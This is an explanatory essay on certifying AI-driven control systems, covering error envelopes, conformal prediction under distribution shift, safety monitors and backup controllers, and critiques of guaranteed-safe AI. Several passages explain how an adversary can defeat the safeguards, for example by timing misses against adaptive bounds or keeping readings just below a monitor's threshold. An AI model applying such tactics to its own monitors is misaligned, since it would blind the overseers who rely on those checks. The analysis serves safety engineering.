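Engineers can enlarge a model until it allows everything they have recorded, instead of asking how wrong it might be. Suppose a model has a car braking at exactly 7 m/s², and three tests give 6.4, 7.1 and 7.3. The braking value has to widen to 7 ± 0.6 to include all three. If engineers can also move the central value, 6.85 ± 0.45 is enough.

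Lützow and Althoff (2024), in *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*, automate this for much more complicated models. They aim for *reachset conformance*, which requires every measurement of the real system to lie in the set of outputs the model can reach. For a model whose equations people trust, the method finds only the ranges of uncertainty. For a grey-box model, it also fits the parameters, and it can learn an entire black-box model. They tested it on simulated and real data.

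The widened model covers all the recorded stops, but the next stop may be worse than any of them. Suppose 99 tests set the range from the weakest to the strongest braking, and the next stop is a random draw from the same conditions. The chance that it falls outside the range is 2 in 100, because each of the 100 stops has a 1 in 100 chance of being the weakest and the same chance of being the strongest. A car that brakes hundreds of times a day would need many more tests or an extra margin. Conformal prediction, a popular way to put error bars on black-box models, relies on similar counting.

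*Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (2026) extends the approach to any model whose formulas can be differentiated twice. It also ranks reachset conformance as the weakest of three ways a model can match a system. Suppose a model allows a heater that adds 1 degree every minute or one that adds 3 degrees every minute. After one minute the room has warmed by 1 or 3 degrees, and after two minutes by 2 or 6. A real room that warms by 1 degree and then by 5 more passes the test because its total is allowed at both times, even though the model can't produce that sequence. This is harmless for a specification such as "always below 50", which can be checked at each moment separately, but it could matter for a rule about the order of events.

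### When the learned part reads a camera

Suppose the drying room's controller gets the temperature from a neural network that reads a dial through a camera, instead of from an electronic thermometer. The equations for the room don't change, but the controller no longer knows the temperature exactly. A *perception contract* is a bound on the network's error, together with the conditions under which the bound holds. For example, the reading might be within 1 degree of the true temperature as long as the light is on and the lens is clean.

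The proof then needs only a small change. The controller turns the heater on when the reading is 45 or lower. If the reading is wrong by at most 1 degree, the true temperature is at most 46, and a minute of heating brings it to 49 at most. If the reading could be wrong by 2 degrees, the room could reach 50, which the specification forbids. Before training the network, engineers can work backwards from the specification in this way to find out how accurate it has to be.

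Proving that a network satisfies its contract is much harder than using the contract, because no formula describes every picture a camera might take of a dial showing 45 degrees. In 2022 Chiao Hsieh, Sayan Mitra and colleagues at the University of Illinois used this approach to verify a lane-following car and a farm robot that drives between rows of crops. For the verification, they replaced each vehicle's vision network with a simple, readable approximation, then measured how often the real network agreed with it. They considered a formal proof of the agreement well beyond existing tools.

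A contract's conditions can fail when a wrong reading is most dangerous, for example if the lens tends to fog up when the room is hot and damp. The contract then no longer applies, so engineers would need another safeguard, such as switching the heater off whenever the picture is blurred.

### How a small error grows

An envelope usually limits the error of one step, but a plan has many steps. The error after each step includes the new error and whatever remains of the old one. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Dynamics Graph World Model*, give a general inequality for this. If each step multiplies existing errors by at most L and adds at most δ, then

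error after n steps ≤ δ × (Lⁿ − 1) / (L − 1),

or n × δ if L is exactly 1. A one-step error of 0.01 gives these bounds:

| Growth factor L | After 20 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| 1.1 | 0.57 | About 1,400 |

In a stable system, such as a pendulum hanging down, small differences die out. L is below 1, so the bound levels off and the same envelope can support a proof about any length of time. In an unstable system, such as a pendulum balanced upright, small differences grow, and long-range guarantees soon become vacuous. Better learning extends these guarantees only modestly. With L at 1.1, making the network ten times as accurate keeps the bound below 0.58 through step 42 instead of step 20.

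Engineers can often avoid the problem by predicting less far ahead. If a controller measures the pendulum again after each step, each new prediction starts with only the measurement error. Jagdt and colleagues' controller predicts at most four steps (0.2 seconds) ahead and accepts a plan only if it ends in a region where a simpler backup controller can keep the pendulum upright.

This is less helpful when effects are slow to appear. An outbreak that grows by 10% a day has a growth factor of about 1.1. A health authority can count cases every morning, but if the effects of reopening schools take three weeks to appear, the authority needs the 20-day bound when it decides whether to reopen them. The same applies to anything people copy from one another, such as a rumour or a bank run.

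The inequality gives an upper limit, and real errors may partly cancel. But a safety proof can't count on that.

### Capping the network's influence

Wang and colleagues also propose a cheaper safeguard. Their model describes a system as a network of connected objects, for example stretches of a river. Fixed, readable rules describe how each object behaves alone and how it affects its neighbours. A neural network may add a correction, but only within a budget ε. If the network's raw output is z, the model uses

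ε × tanh(z / ε),

which is close to z when z is small and never exceeds ε in size. With a budget of 0.05, a raw correction of 0.02 becomes 0.019, while a raw correction of 10 becomes 0.05.

The cap limits the size of the network's correction, but it bounds the model's error only if the error of the readable rules already has a known bound. For example, if the rules alone are within 0.3 of the truth at each step and the cap is 0.05, the corrected model is within 0.35 even if the network is useless. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the cap doesn't prove that the correction points in the right direction.

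One simulation used a model whose spring force was 25% too weak. A correction capped at 0.05 halved the prediction error in familiar conditions, from 0.145 to 0.073, and reduced it by 24% to 41% in three altered ones. An uncapped network did equally well, so the cap did not reduce accuracy here, but the test also produced no serious mistake for the cap to prevent. Another version of the capped correction, which used only local information, made the predictions worse in all four conditions.

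Separating a model into parts also helps people find mistakes, because each part can be repaired on its own, which isn't possible with a single black box. The researchers planted six kinds of fault in a simulated model, including a missing connection and a wrong delay. A program that repaired each suspected part in turn and kept the repair that reduced the error most found the right fault every time. Ranking the parts by the size of their errors found it only a third of the time.

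### How large are the certified systems?

The published examples are small:

| System | Variables | What the program checked | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engine (Abate and colleagues) | 2 | A network with 26 hidden neurons | 215 seconds |
| Satellite docking (Badings and colleagues) | 6 | 158,125 regions and 339 million transitions | About 70 minutes |
| Spacecraft with a low-thrust engine (Mathiesen and colleagues) | 7 | A network with three layers of 64 neurons | 95 seconds |
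| Compressed copy of a larger network (Mathiesen and colleagues) | 3 | 66,947 parameters against 4.2 million | 89 hours |

Progress has been quick in some respects. The older certifier that Abate and colleagues used failed to certify the spacecraft within an hour. The last row is also encouraging for black boxes, because the reference was itself a learned network with no readable equations.

The number of variables is the main difficulty. Cutting each of 7 variables into 10 intervals gives 10 million boxes, and with 20 variables it gives 100 billion billion. Programs that split only the boxes that need it do much better, but the problem remains. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes the usual choice as one between algorithms that slowly produce small abstract models and algorithms that quickly produce huge ones. The networks can also be a bottleneck.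 In *Closing the Loop* (2026), Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett improved considerably on earlier tools for verifying systems controlled by a neural network, but wrote that leading solvers still can't handle the networks and nonlinear motion of practical autonomous machines.

A grey-box design makes this easier because the certifier only has to search the inputs of the learned part. A car may have 50 variables, but if the braking network uses four of them, the region to search has four dimensions. Engineers can also certify parts separately. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* cites recent results showing that reachset-conformant models of subsystems combine into a reachset-conformant model of the whole.

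Both approaches need the unknown part to be small and have few inputs, which is mostly true of brakes, pumps and motors. The unknown part of a patient's response to a drug may depend on hundreds of measurements, and that of a person's response to a message may depend on every word. An envelope for the response to a message would also need a numerical measure of how far a prediction about someone's beliefs is from the truth, and a reason to think that similar messages have similar effects. A limit on slope is hard to defend for messages, because adding the word "not" can reverse what a message asks someone to do.

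### Certificates that change as the system learns

All these envelopes are for a model that someone has finished, or for one that changes in a limited way as data arrive. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably Beyond Static Environments*, sets out a research programme for AI systems that keep learning and carry their certificates with them. It has four parts:

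- Programs turn a formal specification into the reward that trains the system.
- A verifier works throughout training and can reject an update that isn't provably safe.
- The system keeps measuring how far its simplified model is from the real environment, and updates the error bound.
- In an unfamiliar situation, a language model writes a new formal model, and the verifier checks it and returns any counterexamples.

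The third part would make the error bound useful in a changing model. Delgrange's example is a robot that delivers packages in a warehouse. After training mostly in the main corridor, the robot finds a shortcut that its model predicts is safe, but it has rarely been there and has never seen the forklifts that use it. If the certificate includes a separate error bound for each area, the verifier can mark the shortcut as uncertified and keep the robot out until it has more data. The bound could also determine how many steps ahead the robot may plan, since errors grow with each step.

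Researchers have already trained world models with measured error bounds, but Delgrange acknowledges that current estimates are conservative and often assume that the data come from a fixed source or that the system has explored everything. The paper proposes an agenda and doesn't test a complete system. Even with an error bound, people might not be able to audit its models, because a network can invent simplified states that people can't read.

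Keeping the robot out of the shortcut is the easier case, because a program can count how often the robot has been there. The harder case is a change in conditions, which the count doesn't detect. If forklifts start using the main corridor next month, the robot will still have thousands of recorded visits there and a tight error bound, but the bound will no longer be true.

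## Do those error bounds hold when people or conditions change?

Like the warehouse robot's bound for the main corridor, the error bars that *conformal prediction* puts on black-box models hold only if new cases resemble the old ones. But they don't require any limit on how rough or steep the unknown function is, whereas the Gaussian-process envelopes do.

### How conformal prediction works

Suppose a network predicts where a pedestrian will be in two seconds, and engineers want a distance that its error will stay within 90% of the time. They could proceed as follows:

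1. Set aside 19 recorded walks that the network did not train on.
2. Measure how far each prediction was from the pedestrian's actual position.
3. Sort the 19 errors from smallest to largest and take the one in place (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18, rounding up if necessary. Say it is 0.8 metres.
4. Draw a circle with a radius of 0.8 metres around the prediction for the next pedestrian.

The next pedestrian's error will bring the total to 20. If nothing sets the new walk apart from the others, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20. The pedestrian ends up inside the circle if the rank is 18 or lower, which has a probability of 18/20, or 90%. A 99% guarantee would require at least 99 recorded walks.

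The assumption that nothing sets the new walk apart is called *exchangeability*. Formally, it means that shuffling the 20 walks doesn't change the probability of any result. The assumption fails if the engineers recorded the walks in summer and the next pedestrian is crossing ice.

Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average over everyone. Suppose 5% of pedestrians are children chasing balls. The circle could miss all of them and contain 95% of the others, and total coverage would still be just over 90%. An adversary who discovers this can present the system with only such cases, which reduces coverage to zero without any change to the network.

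### Coverage promised and coverage observed

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compares 12 ways of putting error bars on predictions, using seven engineering datasets and conditions that become progressively less like the training data. The hardest tests included concrete older than any specimen in the training data and an engine that developed a new kind of fault.

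*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five models that detect chronic kidney disease, first on patients from the original dataset and then on patients from a different source. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) trained models for eight supply-chain tasks on data from before February 2020 and tested them on data from after July 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic had disrupted trade.

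| Task | Coverage promised | In familiar conditions | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering measurements | 95% | At least 94.6% with conformal methods | 40–75% on average, depending on the method |
| Kidney disease | 90% | 80–98% | 21–25% |
| Supply chains | 90% | 84–100% | 12–100% |

The first two studies tested deliberately severe changes, so their figures show how large the loss can be rather than its usual size. The pandemic was a natural change, and it reduced coverage by 0.1 percentage points in one supply-chain task and by 77 in another. Standard statistical tests detected a change in all eight tasks, but their results were almost no help in predicting which bounds would fail. Heavy dependence on a single input was a better warning sign, although one of the five tasks that Lee's rule flagged lost almost no coverage.

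Some methods in the engineering tests kept their coverage by giving up precision. Gaussian processes sometimes reached full coverage with intervals twice as wide as the whole range of the quantity they were predicting. Coverage also varied by subgroup, and under a mild shift it was 5 to 10 points below the mean for the worst one.

### Repairs for a change in conditions

If engineers know how conditions will change, they can reweight the old data. Suppose 10% of the recorded walks took place in rain, but the car will now drive where it rains 40% of the time. Each rainy walk should count four times as much, and each dry one two-thirds as much. Reweighting restores the guarantee if the weights are right and rain affects the errors as it did before. It can't help with snow if none of the recorded walks took place in snow.

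A careful version of the method then gives no bound. In the hardest engineering tests, this happened 85% of the time on average. Giving no bound is sensible when evidence is missing, but someone still has to decide what the machine should do in those cases. The intervals it did give were not always reliable either. In the tests on concrete, only 67% of them contained the true value.

Engineers who can't describe the change may still be able to limit its size. A theorem in *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) covers this case. Let ρ be the *total variation distance* between the old and new conditions, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. If the original promise was 1 − α, coverage in the new conditions is at least

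1 − α − ρ.

If ρ is 5%, a 90% guarantee drops to 85%. But if an adversary presents only cases from a group that used to make up 5% of the total, ρ is 95% and the theorem guarantees nothing. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) also derives guarantees for a limited shift, using a method that loses less coverage but produces larger prediction sets. All such methods need a limit on the shift. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) says the main obstacle to using the methods in practice is that quantities like these are hard to estimate, especially when there are many variables.

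*Adaptive* conformal methods instead adjust after conditions change. In a simple version, the circle's radius grows by 9 centimetres after each miss and shrinks by 1 centimetre after each success. If more than one prediction in ten misses, the circle keeps growing until misses become rarer. So over a long period, about 90% of predictions succeed, even if conditions keep changing.

The guarantee covers only the long-run average. An attacker could let nine pedestrians cross normally, wait for the circle to shrink by 9 centimetres, and cause a miss with the tenth. Repeating this would keep coverage at exactly the promised 90%, but the attacker would choose when every miss happened. Adaptive methods are more useful when nobody is trying to exploit them and a single miss does little harm, as in forecasting electricity demand. Even then, Lee found that restoring average coverage after a severe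 change made the predictions much less informative.

### When people react to the machine

A machine can also cause the change. If engineers widen a car's safety margin, the car drives differently and pedestrians respond differently, so the data used to set the margin are out of date.

In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) simulated three vehicles that each tried to avoid the others. The error bound allowed at most 10% of predictions to miss, but with a single calibration, 40.4% missed. Repeatedly recalibrating on the vehicles' new behaviour reduced this to 11.0%, and also retraining the predictor each time reduced it to 7.1%. In a simulation with two vehicles, a single calibration led to only 0.3% of predictions missing, against a limit of 15%, but the margins were so wide that the vehicles sometimes blocked each other. Binny and Dixit prove that repeated calibration settles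 if each change in the margin causes a smaller change in the next one. In the three-vehicle simulation, however, the margins from recalibration alone started to drift again when the process ran for longer.

Their guarantee applies once the margins have settled. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, give one for every update along the way. They start with a very cautious margin r, run the machine many times and find the smaller margin q that would have been enough. Before using a new margin r′, they add an allowance for how people may react to the change:

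r′ = q + κ × |r′ − r|.

The number κ limits how many metres other people's paths can shift for each metre of change in the margin, and must be below 1. When q is smaller than r, the solution is

r′ = (q + κr) / (1 + κ).

In a simulation with six small drones, r was 8 metres, κ was 0.6 and q was about 1.31 metres. The next margin was therefore (1.31 + 0.6 × 8) / 1.6 ≈ 3.82 metres. After a few more updates, the margin was close to 1 metre, and coverage stayed above the guaranteed 90%.

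The allowance mattered more in a simulation of a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it. Coverage fell to nearly zero with a single calibration but stayed at about 90% with the new method. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) extends the idea to teams of robots. Because robots on the same mission influence one another, the paper treats each mission as one case. The method can then guarantee, for example, that at least four out of five robots will probably track a target closely enough throughout a mission.

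These are the most promising repairs for machines that move among people, but the evidence comes from simulations in which a formula or program controls how everyone reacts. The car's margin also relied on 1,000 runs for each update, which would be hard to collect on a real street. κ is another limit on slope, which is plausible for people who step a little further aside when a car comes a little closer, but not for someone who panics and jumps back into the road.

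### What 1,000 steps do to a small error

The guarantee also weakens as the number of steps grows. Under the (1 − ε)ⁿ formula from Dalrymple and colleagues, if the chance ε of a model error is at most 0.001 at each step, the assurance is 99.0% for 10 steps, 90.5% for 100 steps and

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

for 1,000 steps. To keep 99% over 1,000 steps, ε would have to be about one in 100,000.

The formula works only if ε holds at every step, whatever has happened so far, and not just on average. If the model makes exactly one error in every run of 1,000 steps, and the error is equally likely to come at any step, the chance of an error at each step is 0.001, yet no run is free of errors. Clustering can also make error-free runs more common. If the model is wrong throughout one run in 1,000, perhaps because of ice, and right in all the others, 99.9% of runs are free of errors however long they last.

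Conformal bounds have the same problem. If a 90% bound held independently at each of 50 steps, it would hold at all of them only about 0.5% of the time. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues avoid this by calibrating on the largest error in each whole path, so that the bound holds at all 50 steps in 90% of paths.

A model error doesn't always cause harm. In Binny and Dixit's three-vehicle simulation, 40% of predictions missed with a single calibration, but only 2.3% of runs had a collision. So the 37% is a lower limit on safety, and the real figure may be much higher. But a certificate can't include a higher figure unless someone proves it.

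### How a backup controller shortens the proof

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that simply switching off an AI system when its world model proves wrong could be dangerous, for instance in a moving car. It is safer to let a powerful controller act freely while keeping a simpler backup ready.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls this the *black-box simplex architecture*. A monitor chooses between the two controllers by checking only whether the system will stay in a *recoverable* state, one from which the backup can still keep it safe.

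In the drying room, the backup could be a switch that keeps the heater off. Suppose it takes effect at the start of the minute after the monitor orders it. At 43 degrees, two more minutes of heating would bring the room to 49 at most, so the advanced controller may continue. At 45 degrees, two more minutes could bring it to 51, over the limit of 50. The monitor therefore orders the heater off from the next minute, when the room will be at 48 at most. If the monitor checks this way every minute, the switch can always keep the room within the limit, and nobody has to predict the whole day.

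This saves a great deal of work, but engineers still have to verify the following:

- The backup keeps the system safe from every state that the monitor treats as recoverable, for as long as necessary.
- The two-step forecast includes everything that could happen in that time.
- The sensors and the switch work, and the monitor finishes each check before the next step.

The first item is still a proof about a long period, but it is easier than the original proof because it concerns a simple controller and engineers have to do it only once.

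A monitor also raises the assurance that the formula gives, if it catches errors before they do harm. Suppose the model is wrong with probability 0.001 at each step, and the monitor catches at least 99% of these errors in time. The chance of an uncaught error is then at most one in 100,000 at each step, and the assurance after 1,000 steps rises from 37% to 99%. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, commenting under Ammann's essay, called monitoring an excellent idea but argued that it would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. That isn't quite right, because the guarantee depends on the model, which the monitor tests. But he has a point that the final assurance may then come more from the monitor than from the proof.

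Catching 99% of errors is hard. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, has worked on systems that give each situation an anomaly score and take a preset safe action, such as pulling over, when the score passes a threshold. The Future of Life Institute reports that setting this threshold is one of the main difficulties. If one situation in 1,000 is abnormal and the monitor raises a false alarm in 1% of the rest, there will be about ten false alarms for every abnormal situation. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the monitor would miss more real dangers.

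Some systems have no safe state to return to. A surgical robot can't always stop halfway through an operation, and an aircraft can't stop in mid-flight. In other cases, the alarm comes too late to prevent harm. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a robot that loses track of a hidden obstacle, predicts a clear path and notices the mistake too late to stop. If the robot moves at 2 metres a second, takes half a second to react and brakes at 2 m/s², it needs 2 metres to stop. An alarm 1.5 metres from the obstacle is too late to prevent a collision, even if the monitor and the brakes work perfectly.

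### Dietterich's objection

Dietterich doubts that better monitors can solve this problem. In a comment under *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, a post about formal driving rules, he wrote that "safety in an open world cannot be proved". A controller can be cautious at the right moments only if the system can detect when it lacks knowledge. Dietterich considers this problem solved for ordinary randomness in familiar conditions. To detect new kinds of objects and events, the system needs an internal representation that distinguishes them from familiar ones, and he thinks nobody can guarantee that it will have one.

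For example, a network might reduce each camera image to 500 numbers. If a new kind of electric scooter produces nearly the same numbers as a pedestrian, a detector that uses only those numbers can't tell them apart. The car will predict that the scooter will move at walking speed, and the monitor won't raise an alarm until the scooter does something a pedestrian couldn't.

The post's author agreed with Dietterich's general claim but defended a narrower one, that a car can provably avoid *causing* crashes under stated assumptions. After other readers criticized it, the author corrected a sentence that had said such cars would only *have* accidents if their sensors were wrong. The revised version makes exceptions for pedestrians who jump out in front of the car, illegal acts and lightning strikes. Dietterich proposed the name "provable safety modulo assumptions" and suggested measuring progress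 by how far researchers can shrink the list of assumptions. The author changed the post's title accordingly.

Dalrymple and colleagues, who defend guaranteed safe AI, also suggest approving a system only for a fixed period, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe mode. They say that engineers should assume conditions will change.

These limits answer the objection only if the system can tell when it has reached them. A clock can show that a certificate has expired, and a thermometer can show that the road is cold enough for ice, but no sensor directly measures whether the street contains a kind of vehicle the designers never imagined. To enforce a limit that excludes such vehicles, the system would have to recognise novelty, an ability Dietterich says nobody can guarantee.

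Physical machines often have limits of the first sort. Engineers can measure temperature, load and speed, conditions usually change slowly enough for a monitor to react, and stopping the machine is often safe. A bound that holds only between 5°C and 30°C can be very useful for a pump or a brake. Dietterich's objection still applies to a machine that encounters unfamiliar objects, but a fence and a short list of permitted objects can prevent this for many machines.

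Those limits partly work for people's movements. A robot can measure how close someone is and how fast they are walking, and can slow down if they behave unexpectedly. The limits work much less well for how people respond to advice, because no instrument shows when someone has begun to trust a chatbot too much, and a backup controller can't make them forget a message.

Methods that guarantee coverage only on average are close to useless against adversaries, because the attacker chooses the cases. A worst-case allowance still works if something outside the attacker's control, such as a motor's maximum force, limits the disturbance. A monitor makes an attack harder, but an attacker who knows the threshold can keep every reading just below it. An attacker can also set off the alarm on purpose. For example, if a car pulls over whenever it detects something it doesn't recognise, anyone can stop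 it with a strangely painted box.

In *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (2025), Dietterich proposes treating safety as continuous work. Operators would look for anomalies, near misses and departures from the conditions the system was designed for, and keep redesigning the system in response. This is compatible with proofs, since operators could use each near miss to find which assumption to correct. But it requires an organisation that stays attentive, which no proof about the machine covers. In his comment, Dietterich warned that the biggest threat is often budget cuts, layoffs and staff turnover among the people who maintain a system.
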